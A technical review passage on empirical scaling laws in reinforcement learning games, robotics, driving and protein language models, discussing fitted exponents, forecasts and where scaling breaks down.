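Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew as many random numbers as it had compute and the highest number won. This suggests that the number of strategies available to an agent may be proportional to its compute, though Jones treats the resemblance as a possible coincidence. The resemblance is only approximate, since a slope of 500 Elo implies a win rate of a little over 70 percent.

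### Other board games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) applied AlphaZero to Connect Four and to Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Their networks had hidden layers 4 to 256 neurons wide, and they trained each size six times. They also tried Oware, in which players capture seeds from a row of pits. The table also includes Jones's result for Hex. The Elo gains and win rates in the table are calculated from the exponents, except for the Hex Elo gain, which comes from Jones.

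| Game | Strength exponent, model size | Strength exponent, compute | Elo gain from 10× compute | Expected score against an agent with a tenth of the compute | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | – | about 1.3 | about 500 | 95% | – |
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 220 | 78% | 0.62 |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 220 | 78% | 0.63 |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 148 | 70% | 0.49 |

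The last column follows from the two exponents before it. If strength grows as N^0.88 with model size N, and as C^0.55 with compute C when model size is optimal, then the optimal N must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The sizes of the best agents in the experiments agreed well with this.

The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago match, even though a player has at most 7 possible moves per turn in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games may share the same exponents, but the results for Hex and Oware make this less likely. Hex has rules as simple as Connect Four's, but its compute exponent is more than twice as large, perhaps because Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider. The Oware exponents are less reliable because the agents were still improving when training ended.

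Both laws hold only until the agents approach perfect play. Even before that, a steady rise in Elo can add little to an agent's score against a fixed opponent. At 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, an agent that starts level with its opponent scores 78 percent after one increase, 93 percent after two and 98 percent after three. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes a similar point about chess programs, which can keep improving but are already strong enough to beat any human.

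Extrapolating the law suggests that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero should have used networks up to a hundred times larger for their training compute. Neumann and Gros warn that the law may not carry over to Go and chess, which are far more complex. A smaller network also chooses moves faster. When every Connect Four agent had the same compute per move, the largest networks fell below the trend because they could search less. Large image generators similarly do worse when limited to a few sampling steps.

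Prediction error was a poor guide to playing strength. On random Connect Four positions labelled by a perfect solver, larger networks were hardly better at predicting the winner, and the largest were slightly worse than medium ones. But random positions may be a bad test. When a later study by the same researchers used positions ranked by how often they came up in play, larger networks did predict the winner better.

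### Where AlphaZero's scaling breaks down

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) is mainly about games in which scaling fails. In Oware and Checkers, ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings achieved higher ratings.

In both games, players remove pieces until one player has none left. Many positions are possible in the middle of a game but relatively few at the end, so the same nearly empty boards come up often in training. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, and late positions seldom repeat.

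Neumann and Gros measured how well Oware networks of different sizes predicted the winner. Larger networks were better on late positions but worse on early ones. Accuracy on early positions matters more, because a short search can solve most endings, while the opening requires judgement. The largest network at first learned to predict the winner from early positions, but lost this ability as training went on.

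One suggested explanation is that the winner from a late position is nearly settled, so its label stays the same throughout training, while the label of an early position keeps changing as the agents improve. A large network would have room to learn many late positions, and their fixed labels would keep it fitted to them while its knowledge of openings decays. The evidence for this is incomplete, since removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem and the pattern was harder to see in Checkers.

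Chess has not given a clear result on scaling. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained a strong AlphaZero-style program on a single eight-GPU machine, but its larger network only matched the smaller one it was expanded from. There was little time to continue training the larger network, so this is weak evidence of a limit to scaling.

### Intrinsic performance

Elo ratings require an opponent, so Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI used a measure based on compute for agents in single-player games. They defined an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach the same average score.

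Suppose a small network needs 4 units of compute to average 15 points in StarPilot, a medium one needs 2 and a large one needs 6. The smallest of these amounts is 2, so every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 2, even the large one that used 6. If averaging 20 points takes at least 3 units, an agent at that level has an intrinsic performance of 3. The 5-point gain in score is therefore a 1-unit gain in intrinsic performance.

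This gives clean curves partly by construction. The most efficient agents always lie on a straight line, because their intrinsic performance equals the compute they used. The experiments test whether all the other agents, which were too large or too small for their compute, follow a regular pattern too. Hilton and colleagues found that they did:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants. I^(−β) takes the place of the loss in a language model's scaling law, with one penalty for a finite network and another for finite experience. The formula fitted three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits for reward, once the earliest part of training was excluded.

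The law can forecast how quickly an untested network would reach a known score. In StarPilot, for instance, an infinitely wide network should match the largest real one after about half as many interactions. However, the law cannot forecast a score that no agent has reached. With ten times more compute, the best agent will by definition have ten times the intrinsic performance, but someone would have to train it to find out whether it scores 21 points or 40.

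Two of the games had a measure that did scale smoothly. In CoinRun, where the agent either reaches a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes followed a power law. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo also followed one, except among the strongest agents.

The exponent for the best model size was 0.40 to 0.65 in the simple video games, about 0.76 in Dota 2, and 0.66 to 0.80 in the digit task. Hilton and colleagues think careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere, but they call their results inconclusive. Like Kaplan's group, they used intermediate results from long training runs instead of doing separate shorter runs, which may have distorted the exponents.

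The amount of training needed varied far more. A network of the same size needs about 2,000 times as many interactions in Dota 2 as in the simplest digit task. The delay between an action and its reward may be one cause. As Hilton and colleagues made the agent in the digit task credit each reward to more of its earlier actions, the number of interactions needed for 99 percent accuracy rose roughly linearly. Longer delays may therefore increase the experience every network needs without changing how the best network size grows with compute.

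### Forecasts at 10 and 100 times the compute

Google DeepMind published the most complete test so far, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. The researchers tried to forecast the best training settings, the best model size and the final performance, and checked each forecast against larger runs. They used two games, StarPilot and Craftax. Craftax is a survival game with randomly generated worlds and a series of dungeons, and existing methods had made little progress on it when its developers introduced it in *Craftax* (2024).

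The experiments began with seven compute budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOPs, testing 49 combinations of learning rate and batch size on four network sizes at each budget. At 10^17 FLOPs, the settings predicted by laws fitted to budgets up to 10^16 scored 32.0 in StarPilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best combinations. The best batch size grew with compute, while the best learning rate changed little.

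Zheng and colleagues then used IsoFLOP profiles to find the best model size for each compute budget. They measured size as M, the number of operations per game frame, so compute C is M times the number of frames. Using budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs, they found that M should grow as C^0.44 in StarPilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. With a thousand times more compute, the network should therefore be about 20 times larger and train on about 50 times more frames. At 10^18 FLOPs, the recommended network was 31 percent too large in StarPilot and 3 percent too large in Craftax, which lowered performance by only 8 and 25 Elo, respectively.

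Hilton's group had found exponents of 0.65 for StarPilot on easy difficulty and 0.54 on hard. The two studies used different learning algorithms and measures of size. Zheng's group also trained a separate run for each budget and adjusted the training settings to it. Similar corrections lowered the exponent for language models.

To rate agents in a one-player game, Zheng and colleagues had every agent play the same 1,024 reserved levels. They compared each pair of agents level by level, counting the one with the higher score as the winner. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, with the rating of a randomly acting agent set to zero. For each tenfold increase in compute, the best rating rose by 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax.

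A lead of 241 points corresponds to a strength ratio of 10^(241/400), or 4.0. An agent with ten times the compute should therefore outscore the other on 4.0/(4.0 + 1), or about 80 percent, of levels. In Craftax, the figure is 78 percent.

| Game | Compute (FLOPs) | Forecast Elo | Measured Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
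| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | +80 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

These are held-out predictions, and the longer ones reach 100 times beyond the fitted range. With an error of 80 points, an agent of the forecast strength would beat the real one in 61 percent of comparisons, rather than the 50 percent expected from a perfect forecast.

In Craftax, the last step, from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs, is less encouraging than the total error suggests. The agent with the recommended size gained only 123 Elo, little more than half the expected 224. In StarPilot, the gain was 210, much closer to the expected 241. Zheng and colleagues trained only one network size at 10^19, so they could not tell whether a different size would have done better or whether progress in Craftax was slowing.

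The average score was much harder to forecast than Elo. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted StarPilot scores well but extrapolated poorly, and it did not fit Craftax scores. Elo is smoother because it ignores the size of each win, so an Elo forecast can predict how often a larger agent will outscore a smaller one, but not how far either will get in the game. The Elo law could not have predicted that the largest Craftax agent would score 54.0 percent, against a previous best of 20.6 percent. That agent also trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier one.

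### A local reversal in Craftax

At smaller compute budgets in Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10^14 FLOPs, worse at 3×10^14 and better again at 10^15.

Zheng and colleagues trace this to the game's rules. On most levels, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the way down. On the first level the way is already open, but surrounding stones make it hard to reach. Agents therefore learn to fight before they learn to enter the dungeon. At around 3×10^14 FLOPs they learn to enter it, which earns more, and stop fighting even though fighting still earns rewards. An agent that replaces one skill with another needs little extra capacity, so the smaller network has the advantage because it plays more frames for the same compute.

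The agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon support this explanation. It remains a conjecture because Zheng and colleagues did not test whether changing the rule about the door would remove the reversal.

They connect it to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues described in a much simpler setting in *Ray Interference* (2019). An agent has to learn two tasks, each with one correct action, and some of its parameters affect both, so improving at one task can make it worse at the other. This does little damage in ordinary supervised learning, because the training data include the right answer however badly the network is doing, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find the right action itself.

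If p is the agent's chance of success, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p in supervised learning. At p = 0.01, the agent's update is therefore a hundred times smaller. When learning one task lowers the chance of success on another to such a level, the agent stays on a long plateau before it recovers. Schaul and colleagues found more plateaus when there were more tasks, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

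Zheng and colleagues conclude that arbitrary environments need not have scaling laws. Game designers can place rewards anywhere, so skills may not build on one another, and one skill may displace another at a budget just above the largest run used in a fit. In Craftax, the reversal was brief and occurred below the budgets used to fit the model-size law, but someone who had studied only the smallest runs would have concluded that more compute calls for a smaller network.

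The reversal may also depend on the learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues tested only an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates their value. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) studies methods that use only value estimates. With these methods, the developer also has to decide how many times to update the network for each new piece of experience. In the paper's experiments, larger batches quickly made small networks' estimates less accurate but did not harm large ones, so the best training settings depended on model size.

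## Robots and driving

The largest Craftax agent learned from 135 billion frames, which a simulator can produce as fast as computers allow, but a physical robot has to gather experience in real time. Language and image models could also start from text and pictures people had already made for other purposes. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow* that robotics has no such supply, because a record of what a robot saw and did, and what happened next, doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. Often a person has to steer the robot by remote control, and Sartor and Thompson (2024) note in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* that this yields less than 24 hours of data per robot per day. Simulators are faster, but models trained in them often struggle in the real world.

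Object position, camera angle, clutter, material and robot body can also vary in any combination. Ten variants of each would make 100,000 combinations, and practice with one variant does not cover every combination that includes it.

### Thousands of trials on a real arm

Success is also hard to measure. Every trial needs a working robot and someone to reset the objects, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If a robot succeeds in 36 of 40 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be between 77 and 96 percent. Reliably telling a 90 percent success rate from a 95 percent one takes over 400 trials of each model.

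Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. They used behaviour cloning to train models for single tasks, mainly pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which are easy to carry between rooms. In separate experiments, the team used up to 32 objects, 32 environments, or 32 pairs that each combined a new environment with a new object. They used about 120 demonstrations for each object, environment or pair.

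A plain success rate was too coarse to separate the models, so testers gave up to three points for each step of a task and divided the total by the maximum. To keep the testers from favouring any model, the team took 21 models to each new place, shuffled them, and started all of them from the same object position. One experiment tested the 21 models at five positions in each of eight places, for a total of 840 trials. Scores from different experiments were still not comparable, because the object positions had changed.

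Lin and colleagues also measured the error in predicting a person's actions in recordings not used for training, which can be done without running the robot. This error tracked the robot's scores closely in some experiments and poorly in others. A model fine-tuned through a small set of added weights had a lower error than a fully fine-tuned one (0.0049 versus 0.0060) but scored worse on the robot (0.72 versus 0.90).

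### Variety counts for more than volume

The gap between a model's score and a perfect score of 1 shrank roughly as a power law in the number of objects, environments or object-environment pairs. Sartor and Thompson put the exponents at 0.45 to 0.84. Each fit has only six points, which Lin and colleagues considered too few to include a constant.

For the mouse task, they forecast that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs, but did not test this. Refitting their raw scores reproduces the forecast, with an exponent of 0.68, but the fit is loose. With one pair, the fitted line gives a gap of 1.26 from a perfect score, although the gap cannot exceed 1. With 32 pairs, it gives 0.12, but the measured gap was 0.08. Improvement was therefore accelerating at the end of the measured range, which makes any forecast far beyond it doubtful.

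The evidence that variety matters is much stronger. The table gives scores in new environments with new objects, calculated from the raw results.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pairs, all demonstrations | about 900 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 pairs, half of the demonstrations | about 900 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 32 pairs, a quarter of the demonstrations | about 900 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
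| 32 pairs, all demonstrations | about 3,600 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Spreading the same 900 demonstrations over four times as many place-object pairs raised the scores by 0.22 and 0.31, while recording four times as many demonstrations of the same 32 pairs raised them by only 0.03 and 0.05. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or roughly 50 per pair. Researchers who count only demonstrations could therefore mistake a lack of new places and objects for a limit to scaling. Speech recognisers had likewise stopped improving with more audio from a familiar source.

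Lin and colleagues turned this into a rule for collecting data: visit as many environments as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. In one afternoon, four people following this rule gathered enough data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. The models succeeded in 87.5 and 90 percent of trials in eight unfamiliar places. This is a good test of the collection rule but not of the power law. Each model could do only one task.

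A larger image encoder raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90, but enlarging the network that generates the movements did not help. The encoder was a pre-trained DINOv2 model, and the same design without pre-training scored 0.03, so much of the variety these robots benefited from came from ordinary pictures. Pearce's group had also fitted power laws to robot video, but with world models of only about a million parameters.

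### GEN-0 and the company datasets

Companies have since gathered far more data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, a dataset growing by over 10,000 hours a week.

The company pre-trained models on different amounts of this data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. It reports that the error in predicting the next action on a given task followed

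L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D is the amount of pre-training data and D_c is a constant. Like Liang's law for image generators, the formula has no irreducible loss, so it probably cannot hold at every scale. Generalist AI uses it to estimate how well a model would handle clothes after training on a billion recorded movements, but reports no larger run that tested such an estimate.

Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as pre-training continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company calls this a "phase transition" and suggests that physical skill requires a minimum model size. It shows no results between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the location of any such threshold is unknown. The plateau also looks much like the ordinary capacity limit that stopped Baidu's small speech recognisers from improving.

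More pre-training also raised success rates on real robots in blind comparisons, including for models with only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. But the announcement's text omits the exponent, D_c and the number of robot trials, and gives compute only as a fraction of what the largest model used. Outsiders therefore cannot check the law or compare its slope with others.

Generalist AI agrees with Lin's group that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published evidence is weak. It compared eight pre-training datasets, and the resulting models' prediction errors on dexterous tasks differed by less than 5 percent. It did not give the datasets' sizes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of volume.

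Generalist AI trained its next model, GEN-1, on half a million hours of data. The company released it in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generalist releases highly capable GEN-1 robotic intelligence AI foundation model* (2026). Generalist AI says that the model "does not solve all tasks".

Another way around the shortage is to film people instead of robots. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person human video and announced that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with each added hour. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, in the newsletter topicqueue, models pre-trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours had average scores of 20, 28, 45 and 53 percent on 14 tasks after some further training on robot data. But at least one task improved abruptly. Success at turning a key in a lockbox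 stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours, then reached 90 percent at a million.

### A robot world model that bends the curve

The best test of a fitted law in robotics is *RoboJEPA*, which Meta's FAIR lab published in October 2026. Its world models have 22 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The data include 6,692 hours of robot actions, about a fortieth of GEN-0's total.

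RoboJEPA predicts image features rather than pixels. A separate, frozen encoder turns each camera image into a grid of features, and the world model predicts the next grid from earlier images, the robot's position and its actions. The researchers measured the average difference between predicted and actual features over nine steps, in scenes that were not in its training data. One set of test scenes came from DROID, a collection of recordings of a real robot arm, and another from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

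They took the lowest error at each compute budget and fitted several curves to the results from models of up to 2 billion parameters. They then checked which curve best forecast the models with 4 and 8 billion. The plain power law with a constant missed by 0.0020 on DROID and 0.0037 on RoboCasa. A law whose exponent changes with compute missed by only 0.0006 and 0.0014, and also did better than two other flexible curves. It has the form

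L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the irreducible error, C is compute, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. On logarithmic axes, the reducible error follows a parabola instead of a straight line. Its slope at any point, which acts as the local exponent, is 2γ ln C − α. With the constants fitted to DROID, this comes to 0.22 at 10^20 FLOPs and 0.43 at 10^22. The plain law has an exponent of 0.15 throughout.

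The reducible error falls faster only because the curve is approaching a higher floor, so a rising exponent is not in itself an improvement. The table shows what the two DROID fits imply, calculated from their published constants.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Error by the plain law | Error by the bent law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 10^22 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10^23 | 0.219 | 0.223 |
| 10^24 | 0.208 | 0.219 |
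| Unlimited | 0.182 | 0.218 |

The two laws are almost identical from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOPs, so a researcher with only those results would have little reason to prefer one. But going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOPs lowers the error by 0.011 under the plain law and by only 0.004 under the bent one. Above 9.5×10^22 FLOPs, just beyond the largest run, the plain law predicts errors below the bent law's floor, which is the limit that no amount of compute can get past. For RoboCasa, the estimated floors are even further apart, at 0.075 and 0.171.

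The bent law still only describes the measured range. Below about 10^18 FLOPs, the DROID formula absurdly implies that more compute increases the error. The researchers also chose the bent law because it best forecast the results of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so those models were not an entirely independent test of it, as a still larger model would be.

The floor also depends on how the models are trained, not only on the robot's world. The models made several passes over the same data, and the researchers think the data is nearly exhausted. The estimated floor fell when the final phase of training added sharper images and had the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two. All the results also depend on the frozen encoder, and an earlier version of it did not produce predictable scaling.

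### From prediction to movement

To act, RoboJEPA receives a picture of the desired result, predicts the outcomes of many possible action sequences, and picks the sequence whose predicted features are closest to those of the picture. In the simulated kitchen, abilities appeared at different amounts of training compute. Models could move the arm to a target at about 10^20 FLOPs, do so while holding an object at about 3×10^20, and go around an obstacle at about 10^21. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10^22.

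Lower prediction error did not guarantee better planning. With the original training, a 300-million-parameter model did better than a 1-billion-parameter model on the obstacle task. With the longer predictions in the final phase, larger models did better again, probably because a planner needs accurate forecasts many steps ahead.

On a real robot arm, success also tended to rise with model size. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67 percent of attempts to grasp an object, 50 percent of attempts to lift one and 27 percent of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 60, 30 and 21 percent. A success rate of 27 percent is still low, even though the larger model's prediction error was close to its estimated floor.

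### Waymo's half a million hours

Driving data is easier to collect than robot-arm data because people drive cars anyway. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, more than 80 times the 5,500 hours in Besnier's study of generated driving video. Waymo's models receive the positions of road users, the shape of the road and the state of traffic lights over the past five seconds. They predict how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds, rather than generating video. Each small movement is a token, so the loss is cross-entropy, as in language models.

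The team trained 84 models of 0.9 to 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets. In IsoFLOP profiles, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is compute. Waymo's summary that model size grows 1.5 times as fast as data refers to these exponents. With a thousand times more compute, the model should be about 78 times larger and train on 21 times as many examples. The product of those figures is about 1,600 instead of 1,000, a sign of how uncertain the exponents are. The team also used the same batch size and peak learning rate for every model, and a lack of tuning had distorted the exponent for language.

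At the same compute, Waymo's best model was about 50 times smaller than the size Hoffmann's formula gives for a language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to learn the rare situations, and that driving requires less stored knowledge than language. Small models are useful because a car has to run them with little delay.

The loss followed a power law in compute, but the points curved enough that the fit needed a constant. The constant might reflect how unpredictable traffic is, or it might come from repeated data, training examples that overlap in time, or scene details the model never receives. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar bend in smaller imitation models, which approached a plateau after about 20,000 driving scenes.

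Waymo then tested whether models with lower loss drove better. Each model was briefly trained further to follow a route, then drove through 30-second simulated scenes in which some other road users reacted to it. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as pre-training compute grew, along a curve similar to that of the loss.

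Earlier research often found that accurate prediction did not lead to good driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models of different designs, while theirs changed only the scale. That is a fair explanation for the different results, but their measure of driving also makes a link with prediction more likely, because two of the three kinds of failure it counts are departures from what a human did, and the models were trained to copy humans. The team warns that its range of compute is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

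In another experiment relevant to the shortage of data, models trained only on the movements of other road users could also predict the Waymo car's own movements fairly well. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. All the observations came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from other sources may be less useful.

### What the published record leaves out

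Sartor and Thompson looked for scaling in 327 papers on robot models and on language models that control robots. Only 13 percent of the papers compared performance at different scales. Those papers yielded 214 series of results with at least three points, and in the typical series the largest amount of data was only ten times the smallest. Sartor and Thompson fitted a power law plus a constant to each series, using the failure rate as the error.

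| Resource increased | Series | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve the reducible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 131 | 0.217 | 24× |
| Model parameters | 34 | 0.172 | 56× |
| Compute | 24, all from one paper | 0.105 | 736× |

Adding demonstrations improved performance much faster on tasks seen in training than on unseen tasks. The average exponent for demonstrations was 0.389 on seen tasks and 0.155 on unseen ones, so halving the reducible failure rate takes about 6 times the data for seen tasks and almost 90 times for unseen tasks.

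Sartor and Thompson conclude that power laws describe robotics well, because their fits explained a median of 93 percent of the variation with the amount of data, compared with 60 percent for straight lines. But a power law with a constant can pass exactly through most sets of three points that level off, while a straight line cannot. They also conclude that robots improve faster with scale than language models do, but for language models they use Kaplan's exponents, which come from fits without a constant and describe loss rather than failure rates.

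The analysis is also biased towards success, so its averages probably overstate how reliably scale helps. It includes only the 87 percent of series whose exponents show improvement with diminishing returns. This excludes any series in which more data or a larger model made the robot worse, along with some that improved very steeply. Sartor and Thompson also acknowledge that researchers tend to report the tasks their robots can do. A task that stays at zero success however much data a team collects may never be published.

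Even taken at face value, these results suggest that reliable robots would need much more data. The best success rates in each series averaged 67 percent, while many factories and homes would need over 99. At the median exponent for demonstrations, going from 67 to 99 percent would take about ten million times as much data, even if the irreducible failure rate were zero. At the exponent of 0.68 from Lin's mouse task, it would take about 170 times as many environments and objects. Both figures extrapolate far beyond short fits, but the gap between them shows how much could depend on whether new demonstrations come from new places.

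## Proteins and molecules

Biologists can draw on billions of evolved protein sequences, whereas robotics teams have to record their own data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape and does a job in a living thing, such as speeding up a chemical reaction. Sequencing is far faster than working out in the laboratory what a protein does, so databases contain many sequences but comparatively few measurements of function.

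A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. Causal models predict the next amino acid from the ones before it, as GPT-3 does with text. Masked models use the rest of the chain to predict the amino acids hidden from them, about 15 percent of the total. Both kinds train on cross-entropy, and guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids would give a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Protein sequences, unlike text, are products of evolution. They exist today because the organisms that carried them survived, and they reflect those organisms' ancestry as well as what the proteins do.

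### Dividing compute for protein models

In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained over 300 models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. They assembled 939 million sequences containing 194 billion amino acids, enough to fit their scaling laws without repeating data. IsoFLOP profiles at seven compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs, showed that the best split of compute between model size and training data differed for each kind of model.

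| Model | Exponent for best model size | Exponent for data | Model growth for 1,000× compute | Data growth for 1,000× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.578 | 0.422 | 54× | 18× |
| Masked | 0.776 | 0.230 | 213× | 5× |

The causal result is fairly close to the equal growth in model size and data that Hoffmann's group found for text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that masked models need less additional data because they learn more from each sequence. Only 15 percent of a masked model's tokens count towards the loss, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Pearce's group found that a similar restriction, combined with vaguer targets, lowered the exponent for model size.

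The loss fell slowly with compute C, as C^−0.027 for causal models and C^−0.034 for masked ones. The formulas have no constant term, so ten times the compute lowers the total loss by 6 and 8 percent, respectively.

Large models did poorly when they trained on the same sequences many times. In one test, models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, making about 13 passes over a database of 15 billion. The larger causal model gained little over the smaller one, and the larger masked model overfitted severely. Cheng and colleagues think masked models memorise faster because they can use the amino acids on both sides of a gap. Adding metagenomic sequences, from DNA collected in places such as seawater and the human gut, removed the problem. A few repetitions did little harm. With equal compute, a model with 2.8 billion parameters and about five passes over the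 larger collection had a perplexity of 10.33 on unfamiliar proteins, compared with 10.21 for one with 10.7 billion parameters and 1.4 passes.

To test their recommendations, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 11 and 17 times the most compute used in the fits. The masked one had 10.7 billion parameters. It used the same compute as the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, a widely used family of masked models, but about a quarter of the training tokens. It did better on seven of eight tasks, including sorting proteins by their fold, where it scored 0.72 against 0.69. The new model also trained on more varied sequences, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new split between parameters and tokens helped. The near tie between the models with 2.8 and 10.7 billion parameters suggests that the split matters little at this scale.

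Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, also found that the best model size grows more slowly than compute, and they saw the training loss level off. Their 35-million-parameter model, trained in a single pass, had a perplexity comparable to that of the largest ESM-2 model, which has 15 billion parameters. But Rogozhnikov (2026), in *protein lms*, a review of the field, points out that rankings by perplexity depend heavily on how closely the test proteins resemble each model's training data.

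The company Profluent developed ProGen3, a family of generative mixture-of-experts models with 112 million to 46 billion parameters. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, the ProGen3 paper, describes using compute-optimal scaling laws to plan the largest model, which was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. According to Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* (2025), the training collection has 3.4 billion proteins and 1.1 trillion amino acids, so the largest model's training made fewer than one and a half passes over the collection on average.

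### Larger models can predict mutations worse

Protein models are useful partly because they can estimate the effect of a mutation without any laboratory data. The usual score compares the probabilities that a model gives to the mutated and original sequences:

score = log p(mutant) − log p(original)

A strongly negative score means that the mutant looks much less like a natural protein, so it is probably less fit (works less well). ProteinGym, a benchmark by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, checks these scores against deep mutational scanning experiments, which measure the effects of many mutations in one protein. It uses Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutants in the same order as the experiment and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

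*RITA* (2022) tested causal models on 94 of these experiments and found that the correlation rose with model size. But Pascal Notin later found that performance in several families of models levels off above about 1 billion parameters and declines above 5 billion, according to Rogozhnikov's summary of his analysis.

In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six ESM-2 models on 154 experiments. The model with 650 million parameters did better on average than those with 3 billion and 15 billion. For PTEN, a heavily studied human protein, the model with 150 million parameters did best. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth and 0.46 with measurements of stability, while the correlations for the smallest model (8 million) and the largest (15 billion) were all below 0.3.

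Simple methods that use a protein's relatives are hard to beat. Hou and colleagues counted how often each amino acid appears at each position in related proteins and used the frequencies as predictions. These predictions averaged 0.36, close to the 0.37 of RITA's largest model. EVE, a small neural network trained separately on each protein's relatives, reached 0.41.

Better design can also replace a lot of compute. *No Generation without Representation* (Eris, 2026) reports a score of 0.390 on ProteinGym for a causal model with 309 million parameters, competitive with masked models that needed 50 to 200 times the compute. In the *ProtLingo* (2026) comparison, larger models still generally scored highest, so the peak does not appear in every selection of models and tests.

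### Why better prediction stops helping

The larger ESM-2 models were better at their training task, and Hou and colleagues argue that this made them worse at predicting the effects of mutations. A model that gives every original amino acid a probability near 1 rates almost every mutation as very harmful, while one that spreads its probability evenly rates every mutation as harmless. In the PTEN experiments, about 20 percent of mutations were harmful, but the largest model gave most mutations strongly negative scores and the smallest gave scores near zero.

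The Spearman correlation falls because the model no longer distinguishes well between positions where any change is harmful and positions where most changes are tolerated. Overconfidence alone would not lower the correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Hou and colleagues measured the ability to distinguish positions separately from the ability to rank the 19 possible substitutions at a single position. The ability to distinguish positions peaked at a moderate level of confidence, but the ranking of substitutions kept improving as confidence rose.

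Across the 154 experiments, performance was best when a model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. At that level, ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well. Larger models tend to assign higher probabilities, which puts more proteins above the best level. They do better on viral proteins, however, because these are rare in the databases and even a large model does not yet give their amino acids too high a probability.

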